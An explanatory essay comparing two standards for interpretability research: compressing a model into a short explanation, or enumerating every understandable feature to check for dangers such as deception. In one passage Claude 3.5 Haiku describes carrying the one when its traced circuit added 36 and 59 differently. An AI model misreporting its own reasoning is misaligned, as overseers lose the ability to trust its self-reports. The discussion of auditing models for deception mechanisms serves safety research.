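# Whether interpretability must compress a model or only make its parts understandable

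## What the dispute is about

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Developers train these networks instead of writing them line by line, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a given model works. They disagree about what counts as a successful explanation. Some hold that an explanation must be shorter than what it explains. Others think a complete list of parts that a person can understand one at a time would be enough to check a model's safety, even if the list had millions of entries.

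The dispute affects what researchers should build. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that might help with safety within 18 months. Whether the older aim was a good one depends partly on whether a full set of understandable parts would have explained the model.

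### The parts of a network

A neural network is mostly a long chain of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The results of each step are called activations, and they change with the input. A model's developers can print all of these numbers, but a printout of several billion numbers doesn't explain how the model works.

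So researchers look for more meaningful units, called features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give gender and royalty as examples. Subtracting the numbers that represent "man" from those for "king", then adding those for "woman", gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the component inside the model and sometimes the thing that component represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

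A circuit is a group of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out one computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum as near 92. Another used what they call a "lookup table" feature, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. That explanation is short and clear, but it doesn't describe what the model did. Any explanation needs faithfulness, which is the degree to which it matches what the model computes.

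Features would be easy to list if each had its own neuron (a single unit in a layer), but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which the network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, causing some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but it stored more than two when they were rarely active, since rare features are seldom active at the same time.

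The standard tool for separating features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model, that rewrites a layer's 768 activations using about 65 of 25,000 features. Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even that did not reproduce the model exactly, so they represented the unexplained remainder with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

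Whether neurons needed untangling is again an open question. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early examples. It estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE features.

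If they are right, the model already contains the parts and nobody has to learn a dictionary. Cleaner parts are easier to understand individually, but there would still be a great many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave its predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

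### Measuring length

Description length is the number of bits needed to state something in a fixed language. Any regularity in data can be used to shorten its description. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with strings of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print a string that repeats 0001. A string of fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed, because the shortest program that prints it has to contain the whole string.

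Most data are partly lawful and partly not, and for these one can split the description in two. If D is the data and H the explanation, the total cost is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation, and L(D | H) the number it takes to state the data to someone who already has the explanation. One of Grünwald's examples is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Here H is Newton's law for falling bodies, and what remains is the small deviation of each measured time from the law's prediction. A cruder law costs fewer bits to state but leaves larger deviations. A curve elaborate enough to pass through every point leaves no deviations and costs a great deal to state. The best explanation is the one with the smallest total.

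The length of a hypothesis depends on the code used to express it. Between any two general-purpose programming languages, the length of the shortest program for a data set differs by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. That difference matters less for very large data sets than for small ones. No program can find the shortest description of every data set, so in practice "the shortest explanation" means the shortest within some restricted family, or the shortest that anyone has found so far.

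### Two standards

The global compression standard requires an explanation of the whole model to be shorter than what it explains. In the formula, L(H) + L(D | H) must be less than the length of a literal listing of D. Whether D should be the model's weights, activations or behaviour is a separate question. The local comprehensibility standard requires each part to be understandable by itself, however many parts there are.

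A similar split predates large language models. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated "simulatability", where a person can contemplate the entire model at once, from "decomposability", where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Simulatability requires more than compression, since an explanation can be a thousand times shorter than a model and still be far too long to hold in mind. Lipton also noted that long rule lists and deep decision trees, which people tend to consider interpretable, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Decomposability is appealing because it permits reasoning about a model, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "without fitting the whole thing in our heads".

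Compressing a model does not guarantee that its parts are understandable, or the reverse. A zip file of a novel is much shorter than the novel, but nobody can read it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Its method was compact, but it made sense to researchers only in retrospect. Conversely, every line of a telephone directory is clear, but no rewriting makes the directory much shorter.

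Sometimes the same explanation meets both standards. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of various sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those that reproduced the images equally well. Narrow dictionaries gave fragments of digits, and very wide ones gave entries that looked like whole memorised digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary between these extremes, whose features resembled pen strokes, which is roughly how a person would break a digit into parts. This result comes from one small data set, and the researchers did not assume that a short description would be understandable. They separately required that each feature make sense without reference to the others, because a dictionary of 25,000 features contains over 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to study.

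Their figures for GPT-2 show the same trade-off in bits. Describing a layer's activations takes 5,376 bits per token with the raw numbers and 1,405 with the SAE, although the SAE version loses some detail. The extreme case is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one entry is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, which looks like a mistake. Their formula adds the bits needed to name the entry to the bits needed to state its strength, which gives about 2,006. Multiplying the two gives 13,993. The SAE description is shorter on either figure, and neither figure includes the dictionary itself, which would need more than 10^600 entries.

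### A table of sums

Addition illustrates the difference between the two standards. A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1,998, which takes about 11 bits to store, so the whole table takes about 11 million bits. The table fully meets the standard of local comprehensibility, since anyone who can read numbers can understand any entry, but it provides no compression because it is the data itself.

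The rule for addition can be written as a short program that prints the table. In a language that already has a plus sign, the program takes a few hundred bits, so L(H) is a few hundred and L(D | H) is zero. Building addition out of simpler operations would take more bits, but nowhere near 11 million.

If 1,000 of the entries are replaced with arbitrary numbers, the pair 417 and 58 might now give 12. The changes follow no pattern in location or value, so no rule will cover them and a complete account has to list them. Picking out one entry among a million takes about 20 bits and stating its value takes 11, so the 1,000 exceptions take about 31,000 bits. With this code, the shortest complete account is the rule plus the list of exceptions. It is about 350 times shorter than the table, and about 99% of it describes a thousandth of the entries. Because the order of the list does not matter,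 a better code can reduce the locations from 20,000 bits to about 11,400, and the whole list to about 22,400.

### Presence and absence

Suppose an auditor has to vouch for the altered table. Whether the auditor can support a claim about it depends on which account is available and on the type of claim. A presence claim is that a model has some behaviour or mechanism, and one good example establishes it. An absence claim is that a model never shows some behaviour on inputs of a stated kind, and examples establish it only if they cover every such input.

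An auditor who has only the table can easily prove a presence claim by pointing to the line where 417 and 58 give 12. Finding that line is harder. Reading the table nonstop at one entry per second would take eleven and a half days. A computer could search it in an instant, but only if it were given a test for errors, because "417, 58, 12" is as readable as the other entries. The entry is wrong only by comparison with addition, so an auditor who looks for errors in the table is already using the rule.

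The rule alone makes it easy to derive claims that something never happens, such as that two even numbers never give an odd result. That claim is false for the actual table, with around 125 counterexamples if the exceptions fell at random. The rule is right about 99.9% of the table, which is enough to support a claim about average accuracy but not one about every entry. Spot checks can easily miss the exceptions. Someone who compares the rule with 1,000 randomly chosen entries has about a 37% chance of finding no exception, and if the table held only one, the chance of missing it would be 99.9%.

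The rule with its exceptions supports both types of claim. To show that a property holds throughout, the auditor proves it for the rule and then checks the 1,000 exceptions, which takes 17 minutes at the same pace. Compression makes the proof for the rule short, and the auditor can check the exceptions because each is understandable by itself. The account doesn't explain why 417 and 58 make 12, because there is no reason. But the list of exceptions must be complete, because if one is missing, the auditor's proof may be wrong and nothing in the account would show the omission.

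One can test completeness for the table by running the program and comparing a million entries. Nobody can do this for a language model, because there are as many possible texts of 128 tokens as there were entries in that impossible dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues call their findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku "existence proofs", which makes them presence claims, and they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A presence claim can hold while the rest stays unexplained, but an absence claim could have an exception in the part that is unexplained.

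The right standard may depend on whether a researcher wants to show that a mechanism is present or that it is absent. A researcher could show that a model has a mechanism for deceiving its users by understanding one circuit well, without understanding the rest of the model. To show that the model has no such mechanism, the researcher needs either a compact account that implies its absence, with some assurance that the account covers the whole model, or a list of features and circuits so complete that checking every item would settle the matter. The proposal to check such a list is known as enumerative safety.

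## The view that an explanation must be shorter than what it explains

People who hold the global compression standard start from the claim that understanding anything means finding the regularities in it. Someone could memorise a table of drop heights and landing times without knowing Newton's law, which describes what those facts have in common.

Using regularities in data makes a description shorter, at least when there is enough data for the regularities to save more bits than it takes to state them. So if an account is as long as a literal listing, whoever wrote it has either found no regularities or not used them. On this view, a table of a million sums doesn't explain addition, however easy each line is to read.

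Compression is also hard to achieve by luck. If researchers fix a code before they look at the data, at most one string in 2^k can come out k bits shorter than its literal listing, because there are too few short codewords. A saving of 100 bits is therefore almost never a coincidence. A plausible story about a feature gives no such protection against coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point to explanations of networks that looked right and later turned out to be incomplete or wrong, and to two research groups whose explanations of what seemed to be the same model contradicted each other.

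Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the link between compression and comprehension by citing the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who argued in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that understanding a thing means compressing information about it into a form the mind can use. They also cite Carl Hempel's view that science advances by unification, which they read as compression across a large set of phenomena. They expect to find regularities inside neural networks because a network develops internal structures that compress information about the world as it learns to generalise. A good explanation should uncover those structures.

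Choosing the explanation with the smallest L(H) + L(D | H) is called the minimum description length principle. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop most of the methods below, told Filan in the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that he and his colleagues prefer "the shortest, simplest explanation for what the network is doing". He was undecided about whether a network has one true decomposition. Even if it doesn't, length is still a reason to prefer one description to another.

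### When sparsity is the only goal

In interpretability, much of the case for this view comes from a flaw in SAEs. The usual training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of few features at a time. A large enough dictionary can always use fewer by adding a single entry to represent two features that sometimes occur together. The objective does not prevent this from continuing until every data point has its own entry. Such a dictionary is perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, but it has only memorised the data.

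Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two dictionaries for a pair of features, A and B, each either present or absent. The plain dictionary has one entry for each feature and activates both when a text contains both. The split dictionary has entries for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B together", so at most one is active at a time. If A and B each occur in 10% of texts, independently of each other, the plain dictionary activates 0.2 entries per text on average and the split one 0.19. The split dictionary is therefore sparser, as it is whenever A and B sometimes occur together.

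Counting bits gives the opposite answer. If a feature occurs with probability p, the best code for whether it is present costs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. That comes to 0.938 bits per text for the plain dictionary and 0.954 for the split one. But if A and B nearly always occur together, with both present in 9% of texts, the split dictionary costs only 0.598 bits while the plain one still costs 0.938. The combination is then a real regularity and has earned its entry. Description length permits some splitting, then, and indicates when to stop. The sort of thing it should prevent is the dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts that earlier researchers had found.

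Sparsity is also a poor criterion for choosing how to represent nested categories. Every bird is an animal, so a dictionary could have separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", which never activate together, or an "animal" entry with "bird" nested under it. Sparsity always favours the separate entries, even when the nested ones take fewer bits to encode. If half of all texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, the separate entries take 1.62 bits per text and the nested ones take 1.5.

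### Counting the bits of a dictionary

To count the bits for a real SAE, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the active features for each data point and, once only, the decoder that turns features back into activations. Naming an active feature in a dictionary of D entries costs log₂ D bits, and stating its strength costs B bits. With L₀ features active at a time, the cost per data point is at most about

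L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

For the GPT-2 SAE, naming a feature takes 14.6 bits and giving its strength takes 7, and 65 such pairs make up the 1,405 bits per token. The formula ignores the bits needed to describe the decoder, on the grounds that they become negligible when spread over a large data set. That is reasonable if the dictionary stays fixed in size as the data set grows. But a dictionary with one entry per data point grows as fast as the data, so the decoder makes up most of the total description length.

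An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so the rule is to set a tolerance for error and choose the shortest description among the SAEs that meet it. For the handwritten digits, the tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150, and training typically took more than 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers then rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, and computed the length of each description. Most of that length seemed to come from stating strengths in narrow dictionaries and from naming features in very wide ones, which is why the shortest description, with its stroke-like features, came from a dictionary of intermediate width.

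This is modest evidence. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the improvement in interpretability as qualitative, and they used description length to pick among finished SAEs instead of training one to minimise it. Picking among finished SAEs would take a lot of compute for a large model.

Their further requirement, that each feature make sense without the others, is called independent additivity. Under it, the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations:

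e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Their example of the requirement is the phrase "the big blue bouncy ball", in which each word keeps its own meaning. An ordinary SAE meets the requirement because each active feature adds its own vector to the output. An SAE with nested features, such as "animal" and "bird", also meets it if people read each tree of features as a unit. The requirement excludes a decoder in which one feature's effect depends on which others are active, even though such a decoder might well give a shorter description. So even the first worked version of the compression view requires local comprehensibility.

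Ayonrinde and Jaburi later judged that counting bits instead of active features had solved three problems for SAEs: it avoided unwanted feature splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the explanation unique. Ayonrinde is an author of both papers, so this judgement isn't independent. The remaining problem, they wrote, is that some features an SAE needs for accurate reconstruction have little effect on what the model does next. A short description of the activations can therefore still use bits on details that don't affect the model's behaviour.

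### From activations to weights

One response is to describe the weights, which carry out the computation, instead of the activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and write it as a sum of other lists of the same length, which they call parameter components. A component can involve many neurons in several layers. They hope that each component is a single mechanism, such as the one that stores the knowledge that the sky is blue, and that researchers could delete it without changing the output on inputs that don't need it.

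Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for components with three properties:

- They are faithful, which here has the narrow meaning that they add up to the original weights.
- They are minimal, so that as few as possible are needed for any one input.
- They are simple, so that each uses little computational machinery. The measure is rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts.

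Dropping any of these requirements would allow a useless answer. Without simplicity, for example, the whole network would qualify as a single component, since it sums to itself and only one component is ever used.

Braun and colleagues derive the last two properties from description length. If there are C components, naming an active one costs log₂ C bits. Stating how active it is costs α bits for each unit of rank. The ideal cost of an input x is then

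L(x) = Σ over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank)

Two rank-one pieces that always act together cost 2 log₂ C + 2α if they count as separate components and log₂ C + 2α if they count as one, so it pays to merge them. The researcher's choice of α determines how finely the network divides. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows without limit every component ends up with rank one. The full objective adds the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components:

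faithfulness error + β × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of active components)

Gradient descent can't minimise this directly, because the number of components and the rank both change in jumps. Instead, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output, keeps the k most influential, and trains those to reproduce the original output by themselves. It also minimises a smooth quantity in place of the rank.

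The researchers tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. In a network that represents five features in two dimensions, APD found a component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right direction (an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too small. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the components were 6.5% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD again found components for the individual functions. Deleting half of the components barely changed the output as long as the ones needed for the given input were kept. However, some components also included part of a second function, and more did so when the researchers spread the same task over two layers.

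These results took a lot of tuning. Filan asked why description length didn't settle the tuning choices, since that is one of its main attractions. Sharkey replied that some quantities, such as the acceptable error, have to stay fixed while one minimises the others, and that he expected a range of best trade-offs and perhaps no single optimum. He also said that the team had found the right k by searching for the value that gave the known answer. This search isn't possible for a language model, because the answer isn't known in advance.

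### The memorised dictionary comes back

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a less computationally demanding and less fragile version of APD. In APD, each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The new version uses rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, and trains small networks to predict how much of each piece can be removed on a given input without changing the output. It tests those predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces predicted to be unneeded. It recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones.

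Those deletions guard against a familiar failure, a decomposition that is only a lookup table. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a table out of weights. It has one component for each data point, which gives the right output on that point alone, and a last component equal to the original weights minus all the others. The components add up exactly to the original weights, only one is active at a time and every output is correct, yet they have nothing to do with how the network works. To exclude such tables, Bushnaq and colleagues require that deleting unneeded components, in any combination and in whole or in part, preserve the output. The lookup table fails this test because the unneeded components that remain interfere with the one that is needed. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for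 the combinations that damage the output most and trains against them.

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, VPD used about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use, counting those active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

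That is the best evidence so far that a decomposition can stop growing by itself. It is weaker evidence for compression itself, since Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the deletion requirement. That requirement tests whether the pieces match the network's computation, and someone with no interest in short descriptions could impose it too.

The short description also leaves a good deal out. The original model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) was 2.71, and with all the pieces switched on it was 2.72. With only the pieces that VPD marked as needed, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original had reached after about 8% to 12% of its training. The deletion test also holds only up to a point, because deletions did far more damage when the researchers searched longer for bad combinations. The KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved and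 is zero when two sets of predictions agree, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an extensive search can exploit meaningless noise, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also say that the length of the weights in use, which they minimise, is only a proxy for the length of a description of the computation.

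Decomposition remains difficult to scale up to larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts of a network that process chosen inputs and leave the rest to one catch-all component. Using about 7% of the computation of a full decomposition, they extracted from a four-layer model a smaller model that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages. In a twelve-layer model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects. The method leaves a large part of the network unexplained, so it no longer aims at a compact account of the whole model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a different form of decomposition, reports that VPD's results on larger models are uninterpretable and that edits based on them work poorly.

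### When compression helps

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, ask when a more compact model is also easier to explain. They distinguish a model's syntax, which is how someone divides it into parts and connects them, from its semantics, which is what the parts compute. The same behaviour can have many syntaxes. An explanation must describe each part in terms people understand, and in enough detail for someone to rebuild what the part computes within a set error. Labelling every part "a mathematical function" would be true but not detailed enough.

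The length of an explanation then has two components:

total = representation cost + interpretation cost

Representation cost is the number of bits needed to state the parts and how they connect. Interpretation cost is the number needed to say what the parts mean, and it depends on the audience. Suppose a new way of dividing the model keeps its behaviour the same and lowers the representation cost. According to the paper's parsimony criterion, this shortens the total if and only if the fall in representation cost is at least as large as any rise in interpretation cost. For example, if the new division takes 1,000 fewer bits to state but its parts take 1,500 more bits to explain, the total grows by 500 bits.

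The criterion follows from the definition of the total, so it can't predict whether compression will help in a particular case. To predict that, Gauderis and colleagues need a further condition called comonotonic coding. The code that measures representation length must rank models in the same order as their ease of interpretation, so that a shorter representation never has parts that are harder to interpret. Every compression then meets the criterion, but a critic of the compression view doubts that the condition holds.

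Gauderis and colleagues base their hope on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi called explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system with implicit explanatory knowledge. If so, the regularities a model uses to solve a task would often match the concepts people use for it. Gauderis and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't assume the conjecture. A researcher can choose a code that favours, for example, sparse or hierarchical models, and if the hope is misplaced, no compression will succeed. This seems right only if the code favours models that people find easy to understand. If it only favours sparsity, and sparse models aren't always readable, compression could succeed and still leave parts that nobody understands.

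The result also requires that the new division preserve the model's behaviour, at least within a tolerance, and that people interpret the parts by the same method before and after. The total is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so lowering it may not shorten that explanation. As for the wiring, the paper cites a theorem that deep networks of polynomial size can approximate any function built from polynomially many small parts, but a polynomial number of parts may still be far more than anyone could read.

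### Short but hard to understand

The main objection to this view, which Gauderis and colleagues concede, is that mathematical simplicity doesn't guarantee human understanding. A zip file of a novel, for example, is shorter than the novel but doesn't explain it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply by giving shortness a smaller role. They require an explanation of a network to be falsifiable and to trace causes through the model step by step, which a zip file doesn't do. They then compare the explanations that pass on several virtues. One is simplicity, which has three measures: conciseness (the explanation's length in bits), the number of entities it posits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Other virtues include accuracy, unification, success on new data (which they call fruitfulness), the use of general laws, and being hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve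 the explanation.

The table of sums and the rule for addition show how much work conciseness still does in this scheme. Both give every entry with certainty, so they tie on accuracy, and they also tie on the formula for unification, which depends only on the probabilities that an explanation assigns to the data. The rule wins because it is shorter, and because it also gives the sum of 1,000 and 1,000, which the table doesn't contain. Description length comes in by another route as well. An explanation E is hard to vary if small edits can't raise

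log (accuracy of E) − (complexity of E)

With complexity measured in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed.

The reply defends the compression view against the zip file example, but weakens it. If conciseness is one virtue among several, a longer explanation can be better than a shorter one because it is more accurate or works on new data, and failing to compress no longer disqualifies an explanation. The reply also doesn't fully answer the objection, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi choose their virtues as signs that an explanation is true, and none of those in their framework measures whether a person can follow it. They consider the right measure of simplicity an open question, and find compact proofs promising, which turn an explanation into a formal guarantee about a model's performance.

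They still accept the view's objection to long lists. They suggest that counting and categorising all the features in a model may not be much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact with their environment. This is a reasonable point about explanation, but a list might still help someone who wants to know whether any of the features is dangerous.

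## The view that a complete list of understandable features is enough

Enumerative safety rests on the idea that a list of a model's features would at least show whether a particular dangerous feature is present, as long as the list was complete. Elhage and colleagues set out this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they ask how anyone could become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. The most promising route they could see was to list all of the model's features.

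### From every input to every feature

Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote that paper, describes the goal in more detail in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). He says the statement people most want from safety research is roughly that a model will never deliberately do some bad thing B in any situation it could be in. Tests can't establish this, because there are too many situations. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah adds that machine learning normally deals with average performance on familiar kinds of input, while this claim concerns the worst case on any input.

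Studying activations instead of inputs doesn't by itself make the problem smaller. Suppose each of the 768 activations in one layer of GPT-2 could only be high or low. The layer would still have 2^768 possible states, or about 10^231, and every extra dimension would double the number. Features avoid this problem if the state of a layer is a sum of parts that each keep their own meaning. A researcher can then study 25,000 features one at a time and work out any state from the features active in it. Olah compares features to the variables in a computer program. A programmer who knows what each variable stands for doesn't need to check every possible combination of their values.

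With a full list, a researcher can try to replace a claim about inputs with a claim about features. The original claim is

for every input x, the model does not deliberately do B on x

and the replacement is

for every feature f on the list, f takes no part in a circuit that makes the model deliberately do B

Nobody can check every input to show that a model never behaves in a certain way, but the list of features is finite, so a researcher could check that none of them produces the behavior. This is what Elhage and colleagues mean by a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of a network's computation. The check rules out the behavior only if the list is complete and the model can't produce the behavior except through the features on it. This depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which is roughly that features account for all of a network's computation.

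Elhage and colleagues expect any model that represents the world to represent its unsavoury parts too. A model needs some notion of deceit to summarise *Othello* or to warn a user about a scam. So they suggest subtler claims than the absence of a deception feature, for example that no deception feature takes part in circuits of certain specified kinds. This is much harder to check than whether a deception feature exists, because the auditor also needs to know how the features connect. A list of 30 million features contains about 4.5 × 10^21 groups of three, so nobody can inspect every possible circuit. An auditor could start from the features related to deception and follow their strongest connections, which is far more manageable but only finds dangers the auditor has already thought of.

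Proponents hope that a full list of features will also reveal the other dangers, the "unknown unknowns", because it covers everything the network does. Someone who reads through all the features may find one that no test would have covered, since a test for deception, for example, only provides information about deception. This part of the argument depends most on the list being complete, so a list for one kind of text is not enough. Elhage and colleagues noticed that features that occur together are often at right angles to each other, so researchers might be able to understand a model on a narrow range of text without undoing superposition everywhere. They rejected this as a basis for safety claims, which have to hold for all the text a model normally sees and for text unlike it.

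Superposition is the main obstacle to making the list. Researchers can't find one feature, subtract it and go on to the next, because its direction overlaps with those of other features. Conversely, someone who had all the feature directions could, with high probability, unfold the activations into those of a larger network without superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore count any method that lists all the features as a "solution to superposition", whether it trains models without superposition, finds the features afterwards or combines the two. In their toy networks, a penalty on activations was enough to remove superposition, but they expected the same penalty to make a serious model of a given size considerably worse.

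Olah calls the plan a "vague, highly speculative idea". It would need a solution to superposition and a way to apply the methods to very large models. In the talk, Olah was fairly optimistic about scaling and much more worried about superposition, because a feature that is active very rarely could go unnoticed and still change what the model does.

### Why the list can be long

Nothing in the argument requires the list to be short, and it could be very long indeed. Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers signals with few active parts from a small number of measurements. If each of n features is active on a share p of inputs, the largest n that a layer with m dimensions can store is about

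n = C × m / (p × ln(1/p))

where C is a constant that the argument leaves open. Ignoring the constant, a layer with 10,000 dimensions has room for about 1.4 million features that each occur once in a thousand tokens, or about 720 million that each occur once in a million. Rare features are common in language models. Elhage and colleagues point out that such models know about several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably turn up much less than once in a million tokens.

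Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reports that Olah was willing to accept a very large explanation of a network, but stresses that this is an interpretation. In this account, Olah pictured interpretability as compiling in reverse, which turns a network into code that people can read. The code might be as large as the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and understandable. A programmer can read one function in Linux and see what it does without keeping the whole kernel in mind.

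Olah also doubts that a shorter explanation is always available. One circuit in an image-recognition network detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and Olah said that there is no simpler explanation of it. On this account, the weights are already the code, and researchers have to supply the meaning of the features that the weights connect. A supporter of the compression view could agree about this detector and still ask whether a thousand such detectors have something in common.

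Another reason to start with the parts is that short accounts are easy to get wrong. Suppose researchers guess that a layer of an image network contains a dog-head detector, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find it. The probe may succeed even if the layer only has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. Olah wants researchers to have an account of the features that they can fall back on to check any broader claim. Similarly, programmers don't normally work in machine instructions, but they can inspect them when they doubt a higher-level description.

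Olah compares the list to a large database, which people can understand through its structure without reading it from top to bottom. In vision networks, features often come in families whose members differ only in some variable, such as orientation, scale or hue. Curve detectors, for example, differ in the angle of the curve they detect, and their weights rotate with that angle. Language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y". If a model had a feature for each of 10,000 words in each of 100 languages, the list would have a million entries, but an auditor could understand them through one rule plus a list of words and a list of languages.

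The weights may help to sort the features. In image networks, Olah and others used a standard matrix method to find the main patterns in the connection strengths between one layer and the next. Related neurons turned out to lie near each other, although the method had no information about what any neuron did. This worked less well in later layers, and Olah had not seen it in language models. He blamed superposition in both cases. Cammarata now blames the mess in the later layers on the design of InceptionV1, the image network used in much of this early work. With newer design features and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. If that diagnosis is right, the later layers of the redesigned network should show the missing organisation, which seems easy to check.

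This view accepts some compression, since describing a million features with one rule and two lists is itself compression. Olah even writes that if there are too many features to understand, researchers have to hope for some structure above them, so that they can repeat the step that took them from activations to features. The two camps disagree if no such structure exists. A million clear but unrelated features would then fail the global compression standard, but an auditor could still check them, even if the work was tedious.

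An auditor who reads only the descriptions of families could miss exceptions. If one word in one language has an extra connection that sets off unusual behaviour, the family's description would leave it out, just as the rule for addition leaves out the altered sums. The auditor still needs the individual entries, or at least a way to find the ones that don't fit the description.

Listing a model's features would be easier to justify if researchers could reuse the list. Olah thinks different networks probably share many features, at least to some extent, and his team found curve detectors in every vision model it examined. In the strongest case, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and reuse it across models. If networks share few features, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

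### How far the listing has gone

In 2023 Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* says their dictionaries had about 2,000 to 100,000 features. Cammarata recalls that the model's median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and the dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 had 30 million.

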